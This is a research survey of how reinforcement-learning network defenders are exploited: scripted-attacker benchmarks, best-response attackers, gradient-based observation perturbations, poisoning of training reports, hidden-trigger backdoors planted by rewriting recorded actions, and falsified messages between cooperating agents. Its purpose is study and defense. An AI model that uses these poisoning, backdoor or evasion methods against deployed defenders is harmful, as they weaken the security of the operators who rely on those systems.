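# Adversarial exploitation of learned network defense agents

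## What a learned network defender is and how it can be exploited

A learned network defender is a program that watches a computer network for signs of intrusion and decides which machines to inspect, clean, or wipe and rebuild. It learns to make these decisions through reinforcement learning instead of following hand-written rules. Developers let the program defend a simulated network many thousands of times, score every attempt, and adjust the program so that actions followed by better scores become more frequent. This approach is appealing for security because human experts have traditionally maintained the rules that trigger alarms and responses, and Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, point out that this upkeep becomes slow and difficult as networks grow and change.

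An attacker exploits a learned defender by using regularities in its responses against it. Conventional intruders look for a flaw in a web server or a weak password, but they can also target the rule a learned defender uses to respond to alerts. If the defender rebuilds a server every time a particular alarm goes off, anyone who can set off that alarm can keep the server offline without breaking into it.

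### The defense task as a decision problem

The usual formal description is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step on a system it can only partly see. Le and Stadler built a POMDP for CAGE 2, a public benchmark, by reading its source code and running experiments in it.

The state is everything that is true of the network at a given step. For each of eleven machines, the model records how far the attacker has got (seven levels, from not knowing that the machine exists to having interrupted its services), which services are running, and which services the attacker has found. This gives on the order of 10^39 possible states. The defender receives only an observation, which is much coarser and shows a scan, an alarm, a confirmed takeover, or nothing of note for each machine. A break-in only sometimes sets off an alarm, and in the benchmark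 itself, a "green agent" that simulates ordinary users causes false alarms.

After each observation the defender takes one action, the network moves to a new state, and the defender receives a reward, which in this benchmark is zero or negative. The policy is the rule that turns what the defender has observed into its next action; in a learned defender it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode of T steps,

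J = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The attacker has no separate place in this scheme. During training it is a script, r, that picks attack action a in state s with some fixed probability r(a | s). Averaging over the script's choices gives the only transition probabilities that the defender ever meets:

P_r(s′ | s, d) = Σ_a r(a | s) · P(s′ | s, d, a),

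where d is the defender's action and s′ the next state. The script has become part of the environment, on the same footing as the chance that a sensor misses a break-in. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, describe the attackers in the standard formulation as "fixed logic embedded within the environment".

The defender learns from regularities in P_r. Some are facts about networks, for example that an intruder needs a foothold on a machine before taking full control of it. Others are habits of one script, such as always heading for the same server by the shortest route. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two, and its objective doesn't reward doing so. Formal guarantees are also limited to the attackers assumed in the model. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, prove that an optimal defender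 exists for their model of the benchmark and give a search method that converges to it. Their model draws the attacker's strategy from a fixed probability distribution, so "optimal" means best on average against that distribution.

### CAGE 2 and its scripted attackers

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in autonomous network defense, and all of them run on a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, released in April 2022. A single defender protects a small company network that supports a factory. One subnet holds user machines of little importance, another holds enterprise servers, and the last holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which has to keep running for the factory to work. The attacker starts every episode with root access (full administrative control)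 on one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine.

Monitor sweeps the whole network for suspicious activity, while Analyze examines one machine closely. Decoy actions set up one of several fake services on a machine. Remove deletes the attacker's malware but works only before the attacker has root access. Restore works even after that, by resetting the machine to a clean state, but each use deducts a point. Eleven of the actions each target one of the network's thirteen machines. With Monitor and Sleep (do nothing), that makes 145 choices per turn.

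The organizers supplied two active attackers. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and tries to gain root access on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third, also named Sleep, never attacks, which tests whether a defender can avoid intervening when there is no threat.

The defender's reward on each turn is

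R = −0.1(h − 1) − v − c − 10m,

where h and v are the numbers of user hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access, c is 1 if the defender used Restore, and m is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The subtracted 1 excuses the foothold that the defender cannot remove. Le and Stadler's model differs slightly here, because it also charges for machines on which the attacker has only an ordinary user's access.

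The scores below are average returns over 100-step episodes. The first four rows are the organizers' baselines, which *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces. Le and Stadler report the other two, for their own method and for CARDIFF, the top leaderboard entry.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −1134.03 | −972.43 |
| Random actions | −726.92 | −566.41 |
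| Simple rule that uses only Restore | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Organizers' learned baseline | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| CARDIFF | −13.76 | −16.6 |
| Le and Stadler | −12.82 | −11.56 |

The policies in the last row had an advantage because Le and Stadler trained a separate one for each attacker, while competition entries had to defend the network without being told which attacker they faced. Even so, learning clearly works in this setting. The best defenders lose about 13 points in a whole episode, while an undefended network loses about that many every turn once B-line has reached its goal (10 for the disruption, 1 for each of three servers under its control, and 0.1 for a user machine).

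Part of this skill is familiarity with the scripts. According to Kiely and colleagues, the strongest class of entries used a selector that identified which script was attacking and passed control to a policy trained against that script alone. Another leading entry relied on one type of decoy against B-line and spread its decoys widely against Meander. Wolk and colleagues also trained a comparison defender that had no false or missed alarms and was told which attacker it faced. Two of their ordinary defenders outscored it against B-line despite working from noisy alerts. They attribute this to B-line following a path so fixed that a defender can anticipate it even with imperfect information. The comparison defender used mostly default training settings, which may account for some of the gap, but the explanation fits how B-line works.

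In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that the CAGE 2 simulator gave some decoys the wrong identity, left some break-ins out of the defender's observations, and reliably applied its penalty for compromised machines only after certain exploits. Attackers and defenders trained in CAGE 2 may have learned to use any of these faults.

### A few turns of one episode

B-line's attack might open as follows, based on Le and Stadler's transition rules and Emerson and colleagues' host tables. In each turn, the defender acts first and the attacker second, and the defender's next observation reflects both actions.

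On turn 1, the defender sets up a fake file-transfer service on the enterprise server Ent1. The attacker learns the addresses of the machines in the user subnet, and the defender receives no alert. On turn 2, the attacker scans User1, one of those machines, and finds a file-transfer service and a remote-login service. The defender's observation now marks User1 as scanned. On turn 3, the attacker breaks into User1 through its file-transfer service and gains an ordinary user's access. Suppose the intrusion detector raises an alarm about the break-in.

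The order of play matters on turn 4. If the defender uses Remove immediately, it evicts the attacker. If it uses Analyze to check first, the attacker gains root access to User1 in the same turn, which reveals the address of Ent1 and stops Remove from working. The defender then has full information about what happened, but only Restore can still evict the attacker. Restore carries a 1-point penalty, the same as leaving the attacker on a user machine for ten turns, and also deletes any decoys on the machine.

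Suppose the defender leaves User1 alone and puts decoys elsewhere. On turn 5 the attacker scans Ent1, and the decoy there, a fake service, appears in the results among the real ones. The attacker cannot tell them apart. On turn 6 it attacks the decoy, fails, and triggers an alert. Kiely and colleagues note that a decoy takes the defender one turn to place and in most cases uses up at least two of the attacker's turns.

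If no defender intervened and every break-in succeeded the first time, these rules would take B-line to the operational server and let it disrupt service on turn 15. Remove doesn't help on that server, because its only real service is remote login, and breaking into that immediately gives the attacker superuser rights.

### CAGE 4

*CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, is a later and larger benchmark from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defense-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its network supports a military base that flies drones, and firewalls split the network into security zones. Five defenders each protect their own part and can send each other only 8-bit messages. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there. The number of machines in each zone changes from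 episode to episode. Simulated users can let new attackers in by opening phishing emails.

In CAGE 4, Remove takes three steps and Restore takes five. The team loses points when a user cannot work, when a user reaches a compromised service, and when an attacker disrupts a machine. Restore has no penalty of its own, but the machine's user cannot work on it while Restore runs. In the most sensitive zone, during the mission phase that depends on that zone, the team loses 10 points when a user's work fails, the same as when an attacker disrupts a machine.

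The official evaluation runs 100 episodes of 500 steps against one attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent. A finite-state machine is a program with a fixed list of situations and a fixed rule for what to do in each, possibly with some randomness. The attacker's behavior can vary a lot between episodes, but its rules stay the same whichever defender it faces, and it doesn't change them after a failure.

### Benchmark scores and worst-case value

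Write J(b, r) for the expected return of defender b against attacker r. The CAGE 2 leaderboard adds up J(b, r) for the scripted attackers over three episode lengths, and CAGE 4 reports it for one script. An operator who has to withstand whichever intruder turns up needs a different number, the worst-case value:

V(b) = min J(b, r), taken over all r in F,

where F is the set of feasible attackers. The scripted attackers belong to F, so V(b) cannot be higher than the worst of the scripted scores. It can be far lower. Take two invented defenders. One scores −12 against B-line, −15 against Meander and −400 against some attacker that nobody has tried. The other scores −25, −30 and −60. The leaderboard puts the first one ahead, and a bank would be better off with the second.

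Much depends on what F includes. An attacker that reads the simulator's internal record of which services are decoys would do very well, but it would not correspond to anything in a real network. Masukawa and colleagues therefore forbid their attack programs to look at such records. An attacker that exploits a bug in the simulator is a harder case, since every action it takes may be legal under the simulator's rules.

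The attacker that achieves the minimum is the best response to b. Finding it sounds like a problem in game theory, with each side trying to outguess the other, but once b stays fixed it is an ordinary learning problem. The earlier averaging works equally well with the roles exchanged:

P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_d b(d | o) · P(s′ | s, d, a),

where o is the defender's current observation, which for this purpose counts as part of the state (as does any memory the defender keeps). The defender is now part of the attacker's environment. Its reactions have stable probabilities, so the attacker can learn them by trial and error, with the same algorithms that trained the defender and with −J as its reward. If both sides learned at once, each would face an environment that kept shifting. A defender whose developers stop training it before deployment spares the attacker that difficulty. Le and Stadler note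 that their own training method could compute an optimal attacker against a given defender, and Emerson and colleagues' MiniCAGE, a simplified version of CAGE 2 that runs up to about a thousand times faster in parallel, can train attackers as well as defenders.

Because J includes penalties for the defender's own actions, an attacker trained this way can lower the return without approaching the operational server, by provoking repeated unnecessary Restore actions. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on whether the lost points represent a real loss to the operator.

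In practice, training only approximates the best response, so it can show that V(b) is low but not that it is high. If a trained attacker holds the defender to −400, then V(b) is −400 or lower. If the attacker fails to lower the defender's score, the defender may be robust, or the training may have stalled. A low V(b) may mean that the policy has a blind spot, a set of reachable situations in which it acts much worse than an available alternative would. It may instead mean that the attacker is strong enough to beat any defender of that network.

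### Kinds of attack

Training against a fixed defender is one of several ways to exploit it. Attacks differ in when they happen, what they target, and how much the attacker knows about the defender.

A poisoning attack happens during training. Suppose a company retrains its defender every month on its own alert logs, and an intruder edits the logs so that scans of the payroll server always appear harmless. The next version of the defender learns to ignore those scans. In an attack at deployment, the intruder leaves the policy unchanged and looks for situations it handles badly. The intruder might discover, for instance, that simultaneous alarms on two user machines keep the defender busy for several turns, and use those turns to enter a server.

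Some attackers change the defender's data directly. Malware on a monitoring system could switch the entry for "malicious process detected" from 1 to 0 while the process keeps running. This is an observation perturbation, and it requires the attacker to already control part of the monitoring chain. Other attackers affect the data only through legal actions in the network. For example, an intruder might scan an unimportant machine to draw attention away from a valuable one. The resulting alert is accurate, but the defender draws the wrong conclusion from it. An attack policy trained to influence a fixed defender in this way is an adversarial policy. Checking the sensors' accuracy does not stop this kind of attack, because the sensors are already reporting correctly.

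A white-box attacker has the weights of the defender's neural network, perhaps from a stolen file or a public release, and can calculate which small change to an observation would make the defender choose Sleep instead of Restore. A black-box attacker can only query the defender or watch it act. It might play thousands of practice episodes against a copy and keep whatever works. This is less demanding than stealing the weights, but an attacker without a copy has to practice on the live network, where every failed attempt risks detection.

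## Falsified observations and messages

An attacker who can edit a defender's observations can make the wrong response look right without changing the network itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a formal model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the network is in state s, the attacker substitutes a false observation ν(s), and the defender chooses its action based on ν(s). The next state and the reward still depend on s, so the defender's mistake has consequences in the real network.

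### Computing a perturbation

The standard methods come from research on image classifiers. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of a neural network's output, which gives, for each input, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower some chosen quantity. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the direction of each effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the version that steers a network toward a particular output:

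x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y_target)).

Here x is the true input, θ is the network's weights, and y_target is the output the attacker wants. J is a loss that shrinks as the network becomes more likely to give that output. The sign function keeps only a plus or a minus for each input, so every input moves by ε in the direction that helps the attacker.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. In this version (the L∞ norm), no single input may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. Another common budget, the L² norm, limits the straight-line distance between the true input and the false one. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε.

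Small changes to a defender's inputs can change its action because their effects add up. Suppose a defender takes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and chooses Restore over Sleep whenever the sum is above zero. The sum starts at 0.15. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. This reduces the sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, to −0.05, so the defender chooses Sleep. Similar attacks work on agents that act over many steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) found that small changes to battlefield reports could mislead a learned commander in a military simulation.

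A pixel's brightness can change by 0.02, but a report on a machine's status usually has only two possible values, "compromised" and "not compromised". To mislead the same defender through such reports, the attacker has to flip whole entries. Each flip shifts the sum by 0.1, so two are enough. Each flip is a much larger change than any of the hundred small ones, and the attacker has to search for the right entries instead of just following the gradient. The gradient can suggest candidates, but it describes the effect of tiny changes and may be wrong about a full flip.

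Network traffic measurements, like pixels, take many values, but they also constrain each other. If a connection sent 10 packets in 2 seconds, its record must show a rate of 5 packets per second. An attacker who raises only the rate to 6 produces a record that no real traffic could generate.

### Poisoned training on a software-defined network

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks that falsify status reports while a defender is still learning. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller monitors the whole network and can reconfigure its switches. The emulated test network had 32 nodes and 48 links. The attacker started with three nodes and spread along the links toward a critical server. The defender could move that server to either of two other nodes.

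The defender saw 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). On each turn it could isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, migrate the server, or do nothing, which made 68 possible actions. A detection system supplied the node reports and caught 90% of compromises without false alarms. The reward depended on whether the server was safe, how many nodes could still reach it, how many the attacker had compromised, and whether the defender had migrated the server.

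Han and colleagues trained defenders with two algorithms. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjusts a policy directly, with several copies of the agent exploring in parallel. Both defenders saved the server when nobody interfered. Counting a node as preserved if it was clean and could reach the server, the DDQN defender preserved 21 nodes and the A3C defender 20.

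In the first attack, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing the reversals that most increased the DDQN's training error. This delayed learning, sometimes greatly, but the defender still found the best actions. The second attack was much more damaging. After each of the defender's actions, the attacker inserted one false negative (a compromised node that appears clean) and one false positive (a clean node that appears compromised) into the report on the new state.

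A single poisoned update shows how this works. DDQN training reduces the squared error

L = (r + γ · Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²,

where r is the reward, s′ the new state, a′ the action with the highest current estimate in s′, and γ a discount on future rewards. The symbol θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. The first two terms form a target, and training moves Q(s, a) toward it.

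The numbers in this example are invented, and both copies of the network give the same values. In state s, the defender isolates node 2.2, an action it values at 1.20. Its second choice, isolating node 3.3, has a value of 1.18. The reward is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the true new state, the best next action is isolating node 2.1, valued at 1.0. The target is therefore 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.40. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the estimate for isolating node 2.2 rises from 1.20 to 1.22.

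The attacker tries each node in turn and notes how far a false report on it would lower the value of isolating node 2.1. Among the compromised nodes, hiding the takeover of node 2.7 lowers the value most, to 0.5. Among the clean nodes, a false alarm on node 4.1 lowers it most, to 0.6. The attacker inserts both false reports. Isolating node 2.1 is then valued at only 0.3, and doing nothing appears best, at 0.4. The target becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, and the estimate for isolating node 2.2 falls from 1.20 to 1.166.

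That is below 1.18, so the next time the defender is in state s, it will isolate node 3.3 instead of taking the correct action. The false report about what followed the correct action caused this change. More immediately, the false report leads the defender to do nothing on its next turn, which leaves the attacker free to move on to node 2.1. In a real neural network, the same weights are used for many states, so each update also shifts the estimates for states similar to s.

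When the attacker could read the defender's network and falsify any two nodes on each turn, the average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Han and colleagues recognized that this attacker is unrealistic because it needs to control reports from many different nodes over a whole training run. They therefore limited the attacker to the nodes that the unrestricted attack had falsified most often, two for false positives and two for false negatives. This weakened the attack, but the defenders still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as without poisoning.

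Attackers without access to the defender's network trained substitutes with different numbers of layers and, in some cases, the other learning algorithm. False reports chosen with these substitutes were only slightly less effective than those chosen with access to the network. Attackers who could falsify only the first three steps of each training episode also did damage. Attackers who knew the defender's eventual best sequence of actions did better than those who opposed whatever action the defender currently preferred, especially against DDQN.

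The attacker in these experiments spread through the network by fixed rules and had to take over every node along its path. The defender saw the status of every node, unlike the defenders in the CAGE challenges. The preserved-node counts therefore measure the damage in a simple network with unusually complete reports, and they don't predict how much damage a similar attack would do against a CAGE defender.

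### An attacker with a partial view

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, repeated the experiment on a network of 100 nodes and 172 links, and this time the attacker knew only part of it. In one setup the attacker could see 34 nodes and 46 links, and in the other 51 nodes and 80 links. The defender still saw everything. It received −1 if it lost the critical server or chose an invalid action, and otherwise

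r = 1 − α · (U/N) · βᵗ − C · r_c · βᵗ − m · r_m,

where U is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, N the total number of nodes, C the number of newly compromised nodes, and m is 1 if the defender migrated the server. The constants r_c and r_m set the costs of a lost node and a migration, and α scales the cost of cutting nodes off. Since β is at least 1, losses at later steps t can weigh more heavily, which encourages the defender to finish quickly. Without poisoning, the best policy preserved 92 nodes in the first setup and 82 in the second.

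The attacker trained a substitute DDQN defender on the part of the network it could see and used that substitute to choose false reports. At each step, it could insert one or two false negatives and one or two false positives. It had to choose the false negatives from a list of two nodes and the false positives from a list of four, six or eight.

The attacks worked against both DDQN and A3C defenders, so keeping the defender's model secret would not have stopped them. They were generally more effective when the attacker saw 51 nodes, because its substitute model then more closely matched the real defender. With six nodes available for false positives, one false report of each kind per step did more damage than two of each. Han and colleagues explain that the smaller attack lasted longer and poisoned more steps of each episode. In the strongest attack, with two reports of each kind and eight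 nodes available for false positives, the defender lost the critical server in almost every run.

This attacker had a partial view, but Han and colleagues gave it an advantage by filling its lists, separately for each defender, with the nodes that an attack without such limits had falsified most often. The experiment therefore shows how much damage an attacker can do with ten well-chosen sensors. An intruder would control whichever sensors it happened to reach, and those might be much less useful. In the researchers' preliminary tests, random falsification was less effective than the chosen method, which suggests that the choice of sensors matters.

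### Reversing the false reports

Han and colleagues tried a first countermeasure in 2018. When an action the defender had not chosen at random earned a positive reward, they raised the recorded reward by 5%, capped at 1, to offset the attacker's pressure against good actions. This made training on the smaller network much less vulnerable, but it did not work well in the 2019 setup.

Their replacement was an "inversion" defense, which reverses the attacker's search for flips that make the defender's preferred action appear worse. For every new report, the defender finds the action it would prefer in the reported state, then tests the effect of reversing each node's status in turn. It applies the few reversals that most raise the value of that action and trains on the corrected record, either alone or together with the original. If the defender identified the false entries perfectly, its correction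 would cancel them.

The method requires a guess at the number of false reports per step, but the defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker sees or can falsify. Han and colleagues tested guesses of one, two and three reports of each kind against an attacker that inserted two. Across these tests, the share of runs in which the defender lost the server fell from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. Without an attack, the defender usually still learned the best actions, and in the DDQN runs where it didn't, it preserved one fewer node.

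A failure rate near 30% is still high for the one server that the system exists to protect. The defense also slows training considerably because it has to test every node at every step. It can also start from the wrong action. In the worked example, the defender preferred to do nothing in the falsified state, so the search would look for corrections that make doing nothing more attractive, and the false report on node 2.7 might survive.

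The attacker in these tests also did not account for the inversion defense. Han and colleagues had themselves noted in 2018 that many published defenses for neural networks failed once attackers took them into account, citing work by Carlini and Wagner that defeated ten methods for detecting falsified inputs. An attacker who knew about the inversion step could choose reports that the search would leave in place or make worse.

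### Poisoning that leaves normal performance intact

Operators would probably notice if a defender that used to preserve 21 nodes now preserved only 3. A backdoor attack is harder to spot. The attacker poisons training so that the agent behaves normally until it observes a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then takes an action the attacker chose.

*SleeperNets* (2024) describes a backdoor that needed to alter less than 0.05% of the training data, but the rewards it inserts can be implausibly large. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows this with a small example. An agent can choose an action that earns 1 point on every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or a target action that ends the episode with nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the first action is worth 99. An attacker who wants the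 agent to prefer the target action has to offer more than 99 points for it, in a task where no reward exceeds 1. A simple check for impossible rewards would catch this, and many training programs already clip rewards to the normal range.

Rathbun and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the recorded action. After an episode ends, their attacker finds steps that led to high returns, writes the trigger into the recorded observations, and replaces the recorded actions with the target action, keeping every reward within the normal range. In a network defender, the trigger might be simultaneous alarms on three printers and the target action might be Sleep. If the defender responded to a break-in with Restore and did well afterward, the edited record would show that it saw three printer alarms, chose Sleep, and did well.

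In several environments, the attack controlled the agent's response to the trigger every time, with little effect on ordinary performance. The test tasks included network defense, Atari games, simplified driving and navigation. A benchmark score would not reveal such a backdoor, because the benchmark's scripted attackers would be unlikely to produce the trigger. The attacker does need write access to at least a small share of the training records.

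### Messages between cooperating agents

An attacker can also falsify the messages that a defender receives from its teammates. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that alters some of the messages arriving at one agent in a cooperating group. The attacker has white-box access to the whole system and can intercept and change messages, and the agents it attacks have no defenses.

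Changing an agent's action is only useful if the new action is worse. Suppose an agent values its three options at 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. An attacker who pushes it from the first to the second has succeeded in a technical sense and achieved almost nothing. Standen and colleagues therefore compare three loss functions, each of which the attacker tries to increase by changing messages. Write p(a) for the share that action a receives when the agent's values go through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Let D(a) be the difference between the best action's value and the value of a. The loss functions are then

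- untargeted loss: −log p(a_best),
- maximum loss: log p(a_worst),
- weighted loss: Σ D(a) · log p(a) / Σ D(a).

The untargeted loss pushes the agent away from its best action, regardless of which action replaces it. The maximum loss pushes the agent toward the worst action, which does more harm but is harder to induce. The weighted loss weights each action in proportion to the damage it would do. In the example, D is 0, 0.1 and 4.0, so the worst action receives about 98% of the weight and the near-equivalent one about 2%.

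The attacker uses the same gradients to choose which messages to falsify, which agent to target and when to attack. For each message an agent receives, the attacker estimates how much a small change to each number in the message would change the loss, then adds up the absolute values. A high total means that the agent is sensitive to that message. For each agent, the attacker selects the few messages with the highest totals, then targets the agent whose selected messages have the largest combined total. It attacks only at steps where that combined total exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes attacks rarer and harder to detect.

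Standen and colleagues used five test environments, none of which involves cyber defense: a navigation game, two versions of a predator-prey game, and two traffic games in which vehicles must avoid collisions at intersections. They tested each with two kinds of communication and three attack frequencies, for a total of thirty scenarios. Agents either share their full observations or use reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), in which they learn to exchange very short messages, here from a set of four.

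Results from the larger traffic game, which has up to 20 vehicles, show why the choice of loss and the timing of the attack matter. In the figures below, agents share full observations and the attacker intervenes in about half of all steps. The first two attacks come from earlier work on timing, which Standen and colleagues extended to the choice of victim. Both attacks use randomly chosen messages and the untargeted loss.

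| Attack | Share of attacked steps in which the victim's action changed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 |
| Attack when the ratio of highest to lowest action value is large | 100% | 0.16 |
| Attack when the gap between highest and lowest action value is large | 96% | 15.23 |
| Gradient-based choices, weighted loss | 99% | 17.29 |
| Gradient-based choices, maximum loss | 99% | 18.03 |

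The attack in the second row changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions. The new methods did better than every earlier one at this frequency, but at the highest frequency the method based on the value gap did better than they did, causing 22 collisions.

The new methods improved attacks in half of the thirty scenarios. In an extended abstract of the same work, Standen and colleagues report a mean improvement of 42% over the earlier methods in those scenarios. Choosing messages by their gradients did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30. The agents that used RIAL were much harder to disrupt. In the larger traffic game, no attack on them raised the number of collisions above 0.67. In a few cases the attacked team scored better than it had without interference, so some of these agents had not learned their task well. That undermines the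 method, which relies on the victim's own values to identify harmful actions.

Some cyber defense benchmarks have several communicating agents. Kiely and colleagues describe the third CAGE challenge, in which multiple defenders protect a network of drones, and the five defenders of CAGE 4 exchange 8-bit messages. Transferring the attack to CAGE 4 would require changing the attack as well as the simulator, because it adds small continuous changes to messages, and an 8-bit message can be changed only by flipping whole bits. Standen and colleagues note that a system with a fixed set of messages could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one. In their RIAL tests, the listed messages are at least 2 units apart and the attacker could move each by at most 1, so this correction should have undone nearly every change. An attacker on CAGE 4 would have to replace one valid message with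 another, which Standen and colleagues did not test.

### Detectors that learn by reinforcement

Some intrusion detectors also learn by reinforcement. A detector reads the record of a network connection and labels it benign or malicious. Zhang and colleagues trained one on CICIDS2018, a public dataset of recorded traffic, and it classified 99.78% of the test connections correctly. They then looked for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that makes many different malicious connections look benign. An attacker who has computed one can reuse it without calculating a new change for each connection.

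The procedure starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through about 600 training connections. Whenever the current perturbation does not change the detector's classification of a connection, the procedure adds an FGSM step toward "benign" and clips the result to the maximum allowed size. A second version replaces the usual loss with one that favors perturbations that dominate the detector's output. Dominance is measured by the correlation between the detector's output for the perturbation alone and its output for the altered connection.

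Each connection has 76 features, and Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only five freely: the number and total size of packets in each direction, and the duration. They recalculated eight others, such as packets per second and average packet size, so that the record stayed consistent. The remaining 63 kept their original values. These rules reduced BIM's effect by more than half.

The perturbation budget went up to 0.04, with features scaled from 0 to 1. At 0.04, FGSM, BIM and the basic universal perturbation still caused the detector to miss about 40% of malicious connections. The customized version caused it to miss about 90% at a budget of 0.03, which lowered overall accuracy to about 65%. Since 38% of the test connections were malicious, these misses account for almost all of the lost accuracy.

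A budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change a feature by up to 4% of its full range, which can be many times the feature's original value. If the longest connection in the data lasts two minutes, the attacker can add almost five seconds to one that lasts a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector's weights, and they altered records in a dataset but sent no altered traffic. It remains unknown whether malware could produce exactly these changes and still function.

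A detector also differs from a responding defender in that its labels have no effect on the next connection, which the training program draws at random. Zhang and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.001, so the reward for the next decision counts a thousandth as much as the reward for the current one. In practice this is ordinary classification. A responding defender changes the network with every action, and its mistakes have consequences that a count of missed connections doesn't measure. One missed alarm may lose it a server, or may do no harm if another sensor detects the same intruder two turns later. The 90% figure therefore describes a weakness in one of the inputs that a responding defender might rely on, and measuring the effect on such a defender would need a separate experiment.

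### Why an attacker with access to the logs would bother

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), which presents a framework called FARLAND for training network defenders, raises an objection to this line of research. Falsifying a defender's observations directly requires extensive manipulation of logs and traffic, and the paper argues that an adversary capable of this could get in without attacking the learned component. The FARLAND work instead emphasizes adversaries who deceive a defender through their behavior on the network. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021), by researchers who used FARLAND at MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs government research centers, still cautions against using reinforcement learning for network defense without robust protection against attacks on the AI itself.

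The objection is convincing against the most damaging result. An attacker who can rewrite the status of any node in a software-defined network has probably compromised the controller or gained nearly equivalent access. The controller can reconfigure every switch, so this attacker could directly cut off the defender or open a path to the critical server. The drop from 21 preserved nodes to 3.3 is best read as an upper limit on the damage.

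Partial access is more plausible. Many security products collect information through software on the monitored machine, and an intruder with administrative control of that machine may be able to suppress or alter what the software sends. When Han and colleagues limited the indiscriminate attacks in their 2018 experiment, the only nodes they left available for false negatives were ones the attacker held from the start. If such a node reports on itself, the attacker needs no further access to hide its takeover. A network operator can make this harder by monitoring machines from the outside, for example by watching their traffic at the switches.

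False positives are harder to explain this way. In the same experiment, they appeared on nodes the attacker did not yet control, so the attacker would need another way to influence the reports. It might scan the node to provoke a genuine alarm, or it might have access to a channel that carries reports from many machines. Neither study by Han and colleagues measured the damage from false negatives alone, the version of the attack to which the objection applies least.

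An attacker could plausibly falsify data through a shared channel, especially when defenders work in a team. An intruder who controls a message relay can alter messages between defenders without having administrative rights on the machines they protect. If the defenders authenticate their messages cryptographically, a compromised relay can still delay or drop messages but can't change them undetected, so the attacker would have to compromise one of the senders to falsify them. Standen and colleagues assume that the attacker can change messages and do not study how it gets that ability.

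The work on intrusion detectors suggests that an attacker can create false negatives without altering any log. An attacker controls much of its own traffic and can add, pad or delay packets. If the detector then labels a malicious connection as benign, the responding defender receives a false report from a sensor that nobody has tampered with. The attacker needs a good model of the detector but not deep access to the network.

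The objection also applies mainly to the initial break-in, and an intruder may have reasons to attack the defender later. Someone with temporary access to stored training records could plant a backdoor and lose that access the next day, when the security team changes its passwords. The trigger would keep working until the operators retrained the defender on clean data or replaced it. This attacker could use the learned component to stay in or return, which may be worth more than anything else they could do with the logs that day.

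## A red-team test of an alert-inspection system

An intruder who cannot alter logs can still influence how many alerts a security team receives. Scans and failed logins add to the queue, and if it grows long enough, the alert about the real break-in may wait for hours. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an attacker could overload a learned defender in this way. The defender decides when a security operations center should call in extra analysts, and takes no action on machines itself. It was a candidate for deployment at centers run by US defense agencies, and four of the study's five authors had also developed it.

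### When to spend the reserve

The center in the study receives an average of 1,919 alerts an hour, and its ten regular analysts can inspect 1,920. In each 15-second inspection, an analyst only decides whether the alert deserves closer study. The regular staff can keep up with new alerts but can reduce a backlog by only about one alert an hour. If 3,000 extra alerts arrived at once, clearing them would take about 3,000 hours, or four months.

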